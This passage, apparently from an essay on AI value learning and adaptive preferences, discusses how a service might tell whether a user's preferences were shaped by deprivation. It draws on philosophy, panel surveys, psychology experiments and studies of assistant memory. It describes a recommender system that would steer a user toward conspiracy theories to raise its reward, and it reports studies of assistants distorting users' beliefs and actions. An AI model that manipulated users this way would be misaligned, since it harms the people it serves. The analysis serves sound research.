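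A defender of process-based tests can drop the requirement that a preference has changed and ask why Jayamma never wanted more. Colburn's test might allow this, since a covert influence could explain why a want never formed as well as why one went away. But the learner would then have to know what Jayamma would have wanted had she grown up with better options, and nothing in her actual history records that.

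Nussbaum also pointed out that adaptation often does people good. A child may want to fly like a bird and drop the wish as she gets used to her body. She wanted something, could not have it and stopped wanting it for that reason, without planning to. All four of Elster's facts are present, yet nobody thinks anything has gone wrong. A learner that applied his test mechanically would flag the child but not Jayamma.

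### Whether the process is what matters

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, turned this sort of difficulty into a general argument that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. As she explains, process-based tests are attractive because, if adaptive preferences were simply those that people had not formed autonomously, a development agency could question them while respecting many different ideas of a good life. But she argues, using examples from work on gender and development, that lack of autonomy does not pick out the preferences that people intuitively regard as adaptive, and that it gives public institutions poor guidance about which preferences to question.

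Cases of both kinds are easy to construct. A woman might think hard about her position, decide that her husband's goodwill matters more to her than food, and eat less than she needs. Her reasoning is careful and her own, but an agency concerned with deprivation would want to know about her. Another woman might love lentils because her family never had meat. No agency should spend time on her preference, even though she has never given it any thought.

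The process theorist can fairly reply that the woman who goes hungry may have no adapted preference and may have made the best of bad options, as Baber says of Vasanti. But this reply works only if she wants the food, so it fails if she sincerely believes that a wife should eat last and reached that view as thoughtfully as people reach their other views. The lentils case is harder to answer, because the process theorist has to distinguish it from Rosa's sewing without mentioning that one loss is trivial and the other isn't.

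Khader is also cautious about the causes that outsiders assign. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* reports her view, from her 2011 book, that it is complicated to attribute women's low regard for education to an absorbed belief that they are inferior. The same women often show a clear sense of their own worth when they compare themselves with their peers. A learner should be cautious too, because the most obvious cause may be a stereotype about the person's group.

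Dale Dorsey went further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argued that when an adaptive preference is problematic, the reason is always something other than the fact that it adapted. If Rosa's isolation at home is bad for her, it would be just as bad if she had chosen it from a hundred options. If she is wrong about the factory's wages, the problem is a false belief, which can arise without adaptation.

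*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* is partly a reply to Dorsey. It concedes that being adaptive is not in itself a reason to think a preference is problematic, but argues that some adaptation involves a distinct error, in which people alter their reasons to fit what they can get. This is a good answer to the claim that adaptation explains nothing. It is less helpful for deciding what to do, because an error in reasoning may do little harm. For example, a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour is irrational, but the error doesn't make him any hungrier.

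Dorsey's argument is also weaker against a learner than against a philosopher trying to explain what makes a preference bad, because a learner might need only a good warning sign. If preferences formed when options were closed off turn out to be bad for people more often than other preferences, then a closed-off option in Rosa's past is a reason to look more closely at her preference, even if it isn't what makes the preference bad. This is an empirical question, and answering it would take an independent measure of what is bad for people.

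### A person whose reward function changes

The learners described so far give Rosa a single reward function, so they cannot even state that she used to want something else. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a model that can. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next and one reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things at a given time, including beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

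T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the next situation is s′ and the next cognitive state is θ′, given the present situation s, cognitive state θ and the system's action a. The system's action can therefore change what the person wants. Each reward function can also score events that occur while the person is in another cognitive state. For example, Rosa at twenty might have had firm views about how she should spend her days at forty.

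In their main example, a system recommends content to a man called Bob, who can be in one of two cognitive states. He starts in his natural state. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts or keeps him in an influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural one. Natural Bob scores a step where the system does nothing at 10 and a step of conspiracy theories at −100. Influenced Bob scores them at −100 and 100 respectively. The totals over three steps are as follows.

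| What the system does | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by influenced Bob | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy theories every time | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The 100 in the last column is the sum of −100 for the first showing, when Bob is still himself, and 100 for each of the next two. Over two steps, the totals would be 20 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing him. So a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will leave him alone if it plans two steps ahead, but turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans three. Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous because no course of action is best by both of his reward functions.

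Critics might say that natural Bob's −100 should grow with the length of time he would spend as a conspiracy theorist, if he dreads becoming one. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers for the same reason, and the two would keep raising them in response to each other. They also acknowledge that adding the scores assumes that 100 from one Bob is worth the same as 100 from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. Including Bob's cognitive state in the description of the situation and using a single reward function doesn't help either. The designer still has to decide whose scores go into it, and the obvious choice, Bob's score at each step, leads the system to convert him.

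Process-based tests look useful here because they are meant to identify which Bob to listen to. Elster's or Colburn's test might disqualify influenced Bob, depending on how the recommendations influenced him. Bruckner's would accept him if, on reflection, he approves of what the system did. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to record that approval, since its reward functions score what happens to Bob. Carroll and colleagues mention a possible extension in which reward functions could score the change from one reward function to another.

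Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired. A nudge gives her energy, and she then wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she will be tired and won't want it. Diana's scores when tired match those of natural Bob, and her scores when energised match those of influenced Bob.

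Many people who would forbid the system to convert Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana, although Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her may be paternalistic. If both verdicts are correct, no rule based only on mathematical structure can produce them, because the two cases have the same structure. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is partly because the model leaves out relevant facts, and that one could try to add them. They doubt that anyone could do so reliably for a system that deals with every sort of influence at once.

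### Would a complete history be enough?

Whether Bob and Diana count against process-based tests depends on what kind of fact is missing, and some of what is missing may be about process. Bob, unlike Diana, presumably came to believe false things, and a process-based test can count deception as a flaw. So the pair doesn't show that such tests fail.

A more similar pair of cases is more troubling. Suppose a factory stops hiring women, and a woman who wanted to work there is frustrated for a year and then, without deciding to, stops wanting the job. Elsewhere, a casino closes, and a man who used to lose his wages there is also frustrated for a year and then stops wanting to go. Neither knows why the desire faded, and both are content and endorse their current preferences. Every input in the table of tests is the same for both, but most people would worry about the woman and be pleased for the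 man.

Elster could accept the result and call both preferences adaptive. He was arguing against people who use contentment to justify an arrangement, and the man's contentment does not justify closing the casino any more than the woman's justifies the factory's hiring policy. If closing the casino was right, the reason was his unpaid rent. This seems to be the best defence of process-based tests, but it also limits what they can do. Such a test can give a service reason to stop treating Rosa's satisfaction as proof that sewing is good for her, but it cannot show whether the outside job would be better.

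Even a full history of Rosa's life would also not show what she would have wanted had the factory been open, and the claim that the closed factory caused her change of heart depends on that. Carroll and colleagues define influence by a similar comparison. A system influences a person if her reward functions follow a different course from the one they would have followed had the system done nothing. They admit that "doing nothing" can be hard to define even for software, and it is much harder to define for a person's whole upbringing. Rosa might be compared with a Rosa whose factory hired women, or with one whose family also approved, or with one whose town had a university. Each comparison could give a different answer about what her circumstances did to her. Everybody would have wanted different things in some other life, so choosing a comparison means deciding which options Rosa ought to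 have had, which is the kind of judgement about what matters that process-based tests were supposed to avoid.

A learner might also misread the history it has. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as the output of the best available learning method if run on that person now, and they stress that such methods pick up moods, appetites and mistaken beliefs as well as preferences. A service that fitted Rosa's reward function six years ago and again today might find that the reward it assigns to the outside job has dropped sharply. She might have adapted, but she might instead have a new baby or have heard a false rumour about the wages.

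Carroll and colleagues conclude that even full knowledge of a person's reward functions, and of how they change, would give no clear answer about which to serve. Each of the eight objectives they compare either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The knowledge they assume leaves out some of what is in the table, such as whether Bob noticed what was happening to him. The factory and the casino suggest that adding information about awareness would not be enough either.

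### What better information can correct

Information can correct a false belief, as it did for Vasanti. Carroll and colleagues mention that a designer could score outcomes as the person would judge them with correct beliefs. This would solve the problem in Rosa's case if only a false rumour about wages had put her off.

Whether information could do more depends on how preferences come about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that preferences are therefore not basic facts about a person. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under separate headings, then weighs the headings against each other where she can, and then acts on the resulting ranking. For Rosa, the headings might be pay, company and her family's respect.

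Information mainly affects the evaluations. If Rosa thinks the factory pays less than it does, a wage slip will correct that belief. But years of exclusion may have changed the weighing, so that pay now counts for little and her family's respect counts for a lot. She can then know the exact wage and still rank sewing first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people don't have to go through the stages every time, because experience can leave them with a stored result that they act on by habit. A new fact about the factory would then change nothing unless something prompted Rosa to reconsider. If preferences work like this, we have little reason to expect information alone to restore a want she has lost.

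Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful about reflection in general. They favour models of choice that allow for limited time and attention, partly because these models tie a person's preferences to how she would act if she were more thoughtful and better informed. This works well for correcting haste and oversight, but it starts from her current values, which now include the weighing that exclusion changed.

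Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by imagining a much better-placed judge. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an ideal observer would be omniscient, and in 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, asked what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state, so a learner can never collect choices or answers from someone in it. The learner would have to predict what an ideal Rosa would want, starting from the actual Rosa's values, either those of the woman who wanted the job or those of the woman who gave it up.

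## How much of a preference's history can be recovered

The relevant change in Rosa's preferences may have happened six years ago, but the service has only fifty weeks of data. To apply Elster's or Colburn's test, it would have to find out what she wanted then, what options she had, and why her preference changed. The ideal source would be a record of interviews that asked her about this every year. Some countries run surveys that come close.

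### Surveys that follow the same people

A panel survey interviews the same people year after year. The German Socio-Economic Panel began in 1984 and the British Household Panel Survey in 1991, and both ask about income, work, family and satisfaction. Because people report their satisfaction at the time, an analyst can see whether someone whose income fell was unhappy at first and content later.

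Ten years of the British data allow a comparison between people who have the same income now but had different incomes before. If people judge their income against what they used to have, those whose income fell to a given level should be less satisfied than those who have always had it, and those whose income rose to that level should be more satisfied. These gaps should close as people get used to the change. Over the longer periods, people whose incomes had fallen were still less satisfied than people with steady incomes, while people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. People seem to have got used to gains but much less to losses. Surprisingly, in the year-on-year comparison, people whose income had just risen were also less satisfied than those whose income had stayed the same.

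German data on poverty show a similar pattern. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used records on almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the poorer they were, and they showed little sign of getting used to it. For some other events, Clark, Diener and colleagues found results consistent with complete adaptation, including marriage, divorce, widowhood and being laid off, but they found little adaptation to unemployment among men. Kaiser (2020), in *People do not adapt*, found no evidence of adaptation to income in either German or British data, which contradicts much of the earlier research.

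On the whole, these surveys suggest that poverty doesn't usually make people content, which gives a learner a reason not to assume that a poor person who seems content has adapted. But the surveys measure satisfaction, and a process-based test is about wants. Someone can be unhappy with her income and still have stopped wanting the factory job that would raise it. Marta, who taught herself to enjoy sewing, would probably report high satisfaction, but Elster did not object to preferences formed that way.

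The usual statistical method also misses the people who worried Sen and Nussbaum most. It compares each person with herself at other times, which removes lasting differences in how people use the satisfaction scale. But a woman who was poor at every interview then provides no evidence of how becoming poor affects satisfaction. Jayamma, who had carried bricks on bad terms all her working life, would be such a case. The method doesn't help either if Rosa's use of the scale changes over time, so that a 7 this year means what a 5 used to mean.

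Labour force surveys often ask people without work whether they would like a job, which is a better question for this purpose. Suppose an interviewer had asked Rosa every year whether she would take a job outside the home, and her answers changed from yes to no two years after the factory turned her away. Her answers would show that she wanted a job before the rejection and stopped wanting one afterwards, but not that the rejection caused the change. The service also couldn't look up her answers, because survey organisations don't release names. Unless Rosa happened to be in a panel and chose to share her file, the service could learn from a panel only how often women in her position change their minds.

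### Asking her to remember

The service could instead ask Rosa what she used to want. This is easy, and she knows things about her life that no survey covers. But people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. The political scientist Gregory Markus showed this in 1986 using data from Americans who had reported their political attitudes in 1973 and again in 1982. In 1982, they also recalled what they had thought in 1973. Their recollections resembled their 1982 attitudes more than the ones they had reported in 1973.

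This error makes a process-based test more likely to miss adaptation the more completely someone has adapted. If Rosa now thinks that factories are dirty and badly paid, she is likely to remember having always thought so. The service would then find no earlier want, and therefore no adaptation under Elster's test.

Her account of her reasons may be no better. In experiments on choice blindness, people look at photographs of two faces and pick the one they find more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes secretly hands them the other photograph. Many don't notice, and sincerely explain why they chose a face they had rejected. If people can make this mistake seconds after choosing, Rosa's explanation of a change six years ago should not carry much weight by itself.

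Asking may also affect what she wants now. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question, so their answers depend on the wording, the order of the questions, and whether they have to choose, rate or set a price. "Did you ever want to work at the factory?" and "Did you give up on the factory?" could produce different memories. The second could also give Rosa a new grievance or remind her of an old one, and the service can't tell which from her reply.

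### Scoring a person's motives

Asking someone about her current motives avoids relying on her memory. The best-known measure is the Relative Autonomy Index, which comes from 1989 work by the psychologists Richard Ryan and James Connell on why schoolchildren do their homework. It scores how far someone acts from her own values rather than under pressure. The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, launched in 2012, used it to measure whether women's decisions about farming were their own.

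In the version used for women's empowerment, the respondent says how true each of three statements is of something she does. One is that she would get into trouble with someone if she acted differently, another that other people would think badly of her, and the last that she personally thinks it is the right thing to do. If she answers on a scale from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true), her score is

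RAI = 3 × (own values) − 1 × (others' opinion) − 2 × (trouble)

The weights sum to zero, so someone who gives all three statements the same rating scores 0. Scores can range from −9 to 9. The table applies the formula to sewing at home, with invented answers for four versions of Rosa.

| Rosa's history | Trouble | Others' opinion | Own values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the job, but her family forbids it | 4 | 3 | 1 | −8 |
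| Wants the job, but the factory won't hire women | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gave up on the job | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Tried both and chose sewing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The index is good at finding the first of these women. A service that saw her score of −8 would have reason not to take her sewing as a sign that she likes it. The index does less well with the woman whom the factory won't hire, because nobody is pressing her to sew and she just has nothing else to do. It can't distinguish the woman who gave up from the woman who tried both, since each sincerely says that sewing is right for her, which is close to what Bruckner's test requires. It would also miss the pressures that Colburn worried about, since a person can only report the pressures she notices.

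A series of scores could be misleading. Suppose Rosa at first stays at home because her husband would be angry if she didn't, later because she would be ashamed, and finally because she believes that a wife belongs there. Psychologists in this tradition call this process internalisation and generally treat it as a gain in autonomy. Her score might climb from −8 to 8 over ten years. Someone worried about adaptive preferences would see the same change as an adaptive preference forming. The early scores would therefore be valuable to a learner as evidence of what Rosa once wanted, but the rise in the score is no evidence that the change was good.

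### Whether choosing changes what people like

A learner might fall back on general psychology. If experiments established that people talk themselves out of wanting what they don't get, the service could treat a factory closure as a likely cause of the change in Rosa's preference. The most famous experiments use the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call this "spreading", and for decades they took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

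In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that spreading can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose a woman likes one poster at 6 out of 10 and another at 4, and never changes her mind about either. In the first round she is a little careless and rates both a 5, so the experimenter picks them as a matched pair. She chooses the poster she likes better, then rates more carefully in the second round and gives them 6 and 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 only because her ratings became more accurate, and her choice was further evidence of what she had liked all along.

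Chen and Risen also offered a general mathematical proof that the design would produce spreading on its own. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, although a more restricted version holds. The poster example doesn't depend on the proof, so the design can still produce spreading on its own. But the proof no longer supports the claim that the old results must be entirely an artefact.

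Researchers have since looked for spreading in designs that avoid the difficulty. In one, a second group rates the items twice before choosing. Any spreading in that group cannot come from the choice, so researchers subtract it from the spreading in the first group. In another, called blind choice, people believe they are choosing but cannot see the options, so their choices cannot reflect their tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Shi note that spreading also appears in blind-choice experiments. *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* reports a further experiment in answer to Chen and Risen. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hila Enisman and colleagues, restricted to designs without the artefact, also concluded that choosing changes preferences. *Constructive Alignment* adds that this happens most often when the original preferences were weak or uncertain.

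So the effect seems to be real, but the service can learn little about Rosa from it. Unlike Rosa, who could not have had the job, the participants could have had either poster. The experiments also deal with mild preferences between similar things over short periods, and she may have cared about the job a great deal. At most, they make it plausible that fifty weeks of choosing sewing have made her fonder of sewing. That would be a further influence on her preference, which no process-based test takes as an input.

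The artefact is more useful to a learner than the effect, because a learner can easily reproduce the artefact. Suppose the service estimates every user's interest in factory work from a few early clicks, estimates it again from a year of later choices, and looks for adaptation among users whose estimates fell from high to low. Many of these users' early clicks will just have exaggerated their interest. The service can check for this by running the same search in towns where the factory stayed open to women. If estimates fell just as much there, the closure did not cause the fall. If they fell less, the difference is some evidence that the closure contributed, but only for the average user.

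### Trials that open a closed option

Elster expected adapted preferences to tend to reverse when the unavailable option becomes available. The direct way to test this is to make the option available to some people at random and compare them with the rest. Economists have run several trials of roughly this kind, usually for other reasons.

In an experiment Robert Jensen published in 2012, recruiters visited randomly chosen villages in rural India for three years and helped young women get jobs in call centres and similar businesses. The industry was new, and hardly anyone in the villages knew about it. Women in these villages were less likely than women in other villages to marry or have children during that period, and more likely to work or continue their education. Their preferences changed too. They said they wanted fewer children and hoped to work more steadily throughout their lives.

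The trial shows that opportunities affect wants, which is the general claim behind the worry about adaptation. It doesn't show that lost wants came back, because most of these women had probably never thought about call centres and so had no earlier want to lose. Some may have wanted paid work all along and not known where to find it, as Baber would suggest, while others may have formed a new ambition after seeing a neighbour get a job. Showing that wants had reverted would have required a record of them from before the opportunities closed, but these villages had never had such opportunities.

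Another trial shows how easily a change in what a woman is permitted to do could be mistaken for a change in what she wants. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. A value learner that tracked one of these women would have recorded her interest in outside work as new, though she may have had it for years.

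Even an ideal trial would only give a result about a group. Suppose 200 women like Rosa say they prefer sewing, and a charity gets the factory to offer jobs to 100 of them, chosen at random. A year later, 35 of those 100 prefer the factory, compared with 10 of the 100 who got no offer. The offers evidently raised the number who prefer the factory by about 25 in 100, but nobody can tell which of the 35 would have changed their minds anyway. Of the 65 who still prefer sewing, some may have liked it from the start, and others may have adapted too thoroughly for an offer to undo. And if choosing something makes people like it more, some of the 35 may like the factory because they went to work there. A trial can therefore estimate how often such preferences reverse, which would help a service decide how seriously to take the possibility that Rosa has adapted, but it can't show how she came to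 prefer sewing.

### What conversation logs and memory hold

An assistant that talks to people has a dated record of what one person said, in her own words, over months or years, which none of these researchers had. By 2026 these records were substantial. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median user had 75 conversations containing 427 messages, and a quarter of users had more than 200 conversations. About one conversation in five contained personal health information, so people evidently tell the system things that matter to them.

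A log like this could supply several inputs that a process-based test needs. If Rosa once wrote "the factory turned me down again, so is there any sewing work near here?", that message records an earlier want, a closed option and the connection she saw between them. Because she wrote it at the time, her later opinions cannot have altered it, which makes it much better evidence than her memory.

But the longest history that Zaman and Hoque could have collected in February 2026 covered only a little over three years, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Rosa gave up on the job before any such history could begin. The logs also leave out people who rarely use such systems, since Zaman and Hoque excluded anyone with ten or fewer messages. They recruited through an online platform for paid tasks. Two thirds of their volunteers were men, and more than three quarters were under 35. Women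 with very few options probably have some of the shortest histories.

An assistant usually carries only a much shorter summary from one conversation to the next, which companies call memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved for 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe. In 96 percent of cases, the study found no request from the user to save anything. Just over half the entries described the user's state of mind. Of those, 73 percent recorded a desire, meaning a preference, wish or goal, while 14 percent recorded feelings and 11 percent recorded beliefs.

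Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each entry with what the user had written. It classified 77 percent of the entries as direct statements or fair paraphrases, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system saved the entry "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but not something the user had said.

The same shortening would do more damage to Rosa's message. A summary would probably keep "User is looking for sewing work" and drop the factory. The entry would be true but would lack everything a process-based test could use. Zaman and Hoque found a similar pattern in health, where the system recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits. They also quote OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory process called Dreaming, which combines many conversations in the background to provide "the freshest, most relevant context".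 Favoring recent information makes sense when someone has changed her travel plans, but a system that replaces old wants with new ones erases the evidence that her wants have changed.

A service could avoid this by keeping dated entries and never overwriting them. It could also record what it showed each user, which is one part of Rosa's options that it can know exactly. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences form, and the service could ask about those in advance. Rosa might say that she would be happy to lose interest in the factory after trying it but not after being turned away. None of this recovers the past six years, but it would give the service a history to work from later.

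### Classifying influence at scale

The largest attempt to detect influence in real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for ways an assistant might lead a user to form false beliefs about the world, make value judgements that don't reflect her own values, or act in ways that don't reflect them.

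A small language model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a four-point scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one point of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent.

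These ratings measure the potential for harm because Sharma and colleagues could not see what the users valued. If someone asks an assistant whether her husband is a bad man and accepts the answer, the assistant may have replaced her judgement or merely agreed with it. To identify actual harm, they looked for signs such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted actions in 0.018 percent of conversations, including some where people sent messages the assistant had written and then said things like "it wasn't me". They confirmed no cases of distorted value judgements, but warn that this doesn't mean there were none.

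The zero is about what one would expect even if such cases were common, because people regret only influences they have noticed and rejected, not the covert ones Colburn described. Someone whose values have shifted to fit her circumstances has no reason to complain about the change. Most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a service could not substitute these ratings for the considered approval that Bruckner's test requires.

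The study also sets aside the main cause of adaptive preferences. Sharma and colleagues asked whether people are empowered within their situation, whatever it is, and they hold that even a prisoner can be. By this definition, Rosa counts as empowered if she correctly believes that the factory is closed to her and takes up sewing because it fits the values she now has. That is reasonable for a study of how an assistant affects people, but it means the classifiers provide evidence about only one possible cause of her preference, the assistant, and none about the closed factory.

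### The price of a fuller record

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately to protect users' privacy, but a process-based test has to connect what Rosa says today with what she said years ago. It also needs the most sensitive details of her life, such as who forbade her to work, what she feared and whether she was pregnant at the time.

Companies already hold a lot of this kind of material. Dash and colleagues judged that 28 percent of the memory entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and that 7 percent fell into its specially protected categories, most often health. This was despite OpenAI's stated policy of not saving sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues also offer a tool that rewrites a user's question before she sends it so that it reveals less about her. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question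 about strategies for quitting. Applied to Rosa's message about the factory, the tool might produce "What sewing jobs are available near here?", which would protect her privacy by removing her history.

For someone like Rosa, the risk may come from her family rather than the company. If they forbade the job and share a phone with her, a saved entry saying she still wants it could get her into serious trouble, so she may have good reason to keep her real wants out of the log. The people whose histories are most needed for a process-based test will often be those most at risk if they record them.

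### Guessing the history from her sex or class

A service that can't find out what happened to Rosa might try to infer it from her gender, where she lives and roughly what she earns. Recommendation systems already work in a similar way. Franklin and colleagues explain that collaborative filtering, a standard recommendation method, assumes that a person's preferences resemble those of other users with similar behaviour or a similar background.

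A person can correct a guess about their present tastes. Suppose the service assumes from Rosa's sex that she has a 60 percent chance of preferring home work by 2 units and a 40 percent chance of preferring the outside job by 2 units. If both jobs are open and she takes the outside one, a single week lowers the probability that she prefers home work from 60 percent to about 17 percent.

A guess about her history doesn't behave like this. Suppose research shows that 60 percent of the women who sew at home in towns like Rosa's once wanted other work and gave it up. The service therefore assigns her a 60 percent chance of having adapted. Her present choices can't show whether she gave up on other work or tried both kinds, so the figure stays at 60 percent however long the service observes her. She can show that she is one of the other 40 percent only by telling the service about her past, and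 only if it accepts her account.

The guess would also lead the service to treat people with identical records differently. If a man in the same town sewed at home for fifty weeks, the service would probably take him at his word. Khader's warning about stereotypes applies especially here, because a person who is told that women like her only think they prefer sewing has no good way to reply. Saying that she is happy with her choice wouldn't help, since an adapted person would say the same.

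Group membership is much better evidence about a person's options. If the factory's records show that it hired no women before last year, the service can conclude from Rosa's sex that the factory was closed to her until then, without assuming anything about her character. Laws, job advertisements and school admission rules can supply similar facts about people who left no personal record. These sources establish what was closed to Rosa and when, but whether she had wanted it is a fact about her in particular, and for most people in her position nobody recorded it.

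## What content-based tests need to know

A value learner applying a content-based test needs to know what sewing at home leaves Rosa with, not whether she ever wanted the outside job. If it leaves her with less than anyone should have, her preference is suspect however it came about.

To run a content-based test, a value learner needs a list of goods, a threshold for how much of each good is enough, and a rule for combining shortfalls into one verdict. It has to work out how much of each good the person has now and how much she would have if she got what she prefers. It then flags the preference if satisfying it would keep her below the threshold.

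This procedure handles several cases that are hard for process-based tests. The child who stops wanting to fly loses nothing that belongs on a list of basic goods. The woman who loves lentils passes if she eats well enough. Jayamma's wages and working conditions can fall short even if she never wanted better ones. The test also distinguishes the closed factory from the closed casino, because the list could plausibly include a fair chance of work but not a place to gamble.

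### Nussbaum's list

The best-known list in this debate is Nussbaum's. She names ten central capabilities:

- life of a normal length
- bodily health, including food and shelter
- bodily integrity, which covers moving about freely and being safe from violence
- senses, imagination and thought, which depend on education
- emotions, such as being able to love and grieve without constant fear
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and reflect on a plan for one's life
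- affiliation, or living with others and having their respect
- living with concern for other species and the natural world
- play
- control over one's environment, which includes political participation, property and an equal chance to find work

Rosa's preference most obviously concerns the last of these. It may also concern affiliation, if sewing keeps her alone all day. But the entries are broad, and a learner would need to know how much company is enough. Nussbaum holds that governments should secure a threshold level of every capability for every citizen. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, say this threshold is unclear. A designer would have to invent one, perhaps a minimum number of conversations a week, and another designer could reasonably pick a different number.

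Nussbaum turned to content because of cases like the child who wants to fly. If some adaptation is good for people, a critic of adaptation needs an account of what people have a right to expect, and her list supplies one. In the early 1990s she justified the list by arguing that it describes what makes a life human, so the goods on it are valuable in themselves whether or not a person wants them. By the late 1990s she defended it as something that people with very different religions and philosophies could all accept for political purposes.

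Nussbaum's list alone is not enough to identify adaptive preferences. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, notes that Nussbaum gives examples but never defines the term, and tries to reconstruct a definition from her work. The clearest rule Terlazzo found concerns habituated preferences, which people hold because they are used to their circumstances. When a society weighs its members' preferences, a habituated preference to go without something on the list does not count, but an equally habituated preference to have it does. Suppose Rosa grew up assuming that girls don't go to school, a woman in the next town grew up assuming that they do, and neither has ever thought about it. A learner that followed Nussbaum's rule would discard Rosa's preference and count the other woman's. A purely process-based test could not justify treating them differently.

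The rule doesn't cover a preference against a listed good that someone reached without deprivation. Terlazzo, who grew up in a community that expected girls to attend school, imagines having come to believe that women should not. A test based on content alone would count her preference as adaptive. Exempting it because she had the opportunity all along would add a fact about history to the test. She considers one such mixed definition, in which an adaptive preference is a lack of desire for something on the list, formed when the person did not have the capability for it. A learner could apply this definition without finding an earlier desire or proving what caused the preference, but it would still need to know which options were open when the preference formed. Public records can sometimes show this.

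### A list with weights and a cut-off

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index is an example of a list with set thresholds and weights. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and a research group at Oxford University produce it. The current edition, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people and counts 1.2 billion of them, or 18.9 percent, as poor. The index measures household poverty, not preferences, but a content-based test could borrow its method.

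UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) sets out that method for the previous edition. Health, education and standard of living each have a third of the weight. Health and education have two indicators each, so each of those indicators has a weight of 1/6. Standard of living has six, with a weight of 1/18 each. A household's score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which it falls short. If the score is 1/3 or more, everyone in the household counts as poor. UNDP calls people vulnerable if their household's score is at least 1/5 but below 1/3.

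Suppose Rosa's household falls short on four of the ten indicators.

| Indicator | A household falls short if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | nobody old enough to have finished six years of school has done so | 1/6 |
| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Housing | the floor, walls or roof are of inadequate material, such as mud or cardboard | 1/18 |
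| Assets | it has no car or truck, and no more than one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone, a bicycle and a refrigerator | 1/18 |

The household's score is

1/6 + 1/18 + 1/18 + 1/18 = 6/18 = 1/3

This is exactly the cut-off, so Rosa counts as poor, and a learner that used the index would flag her preference for sewing if sewing would keep her poor. Suppose the family's only listed item is a telephone, and a cousin gives them an old radio. They no longer fall short on assets, so their score drops to 5/18, or about 28 percent. The learner no longer flags Rosa's preference, although nothing about her or her sewing has changed.

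Every cut-off produces cases like this. A learner could reduce the problem by using the score itself, which would also distinguish a household at 33 percent from one at 72 percent. But the score would still depend on the weights. A household that falls short on five of the six standard-of-living indicators scores 5/18 and doesn't count as poor. A household with one undernourished member and one child out of school falls short on only two indicators, but scores 1/3 and does count as poor. If all ten indicators had equal weight, the scores would be 1/2 and 1/5, and the classifications would be reversed.

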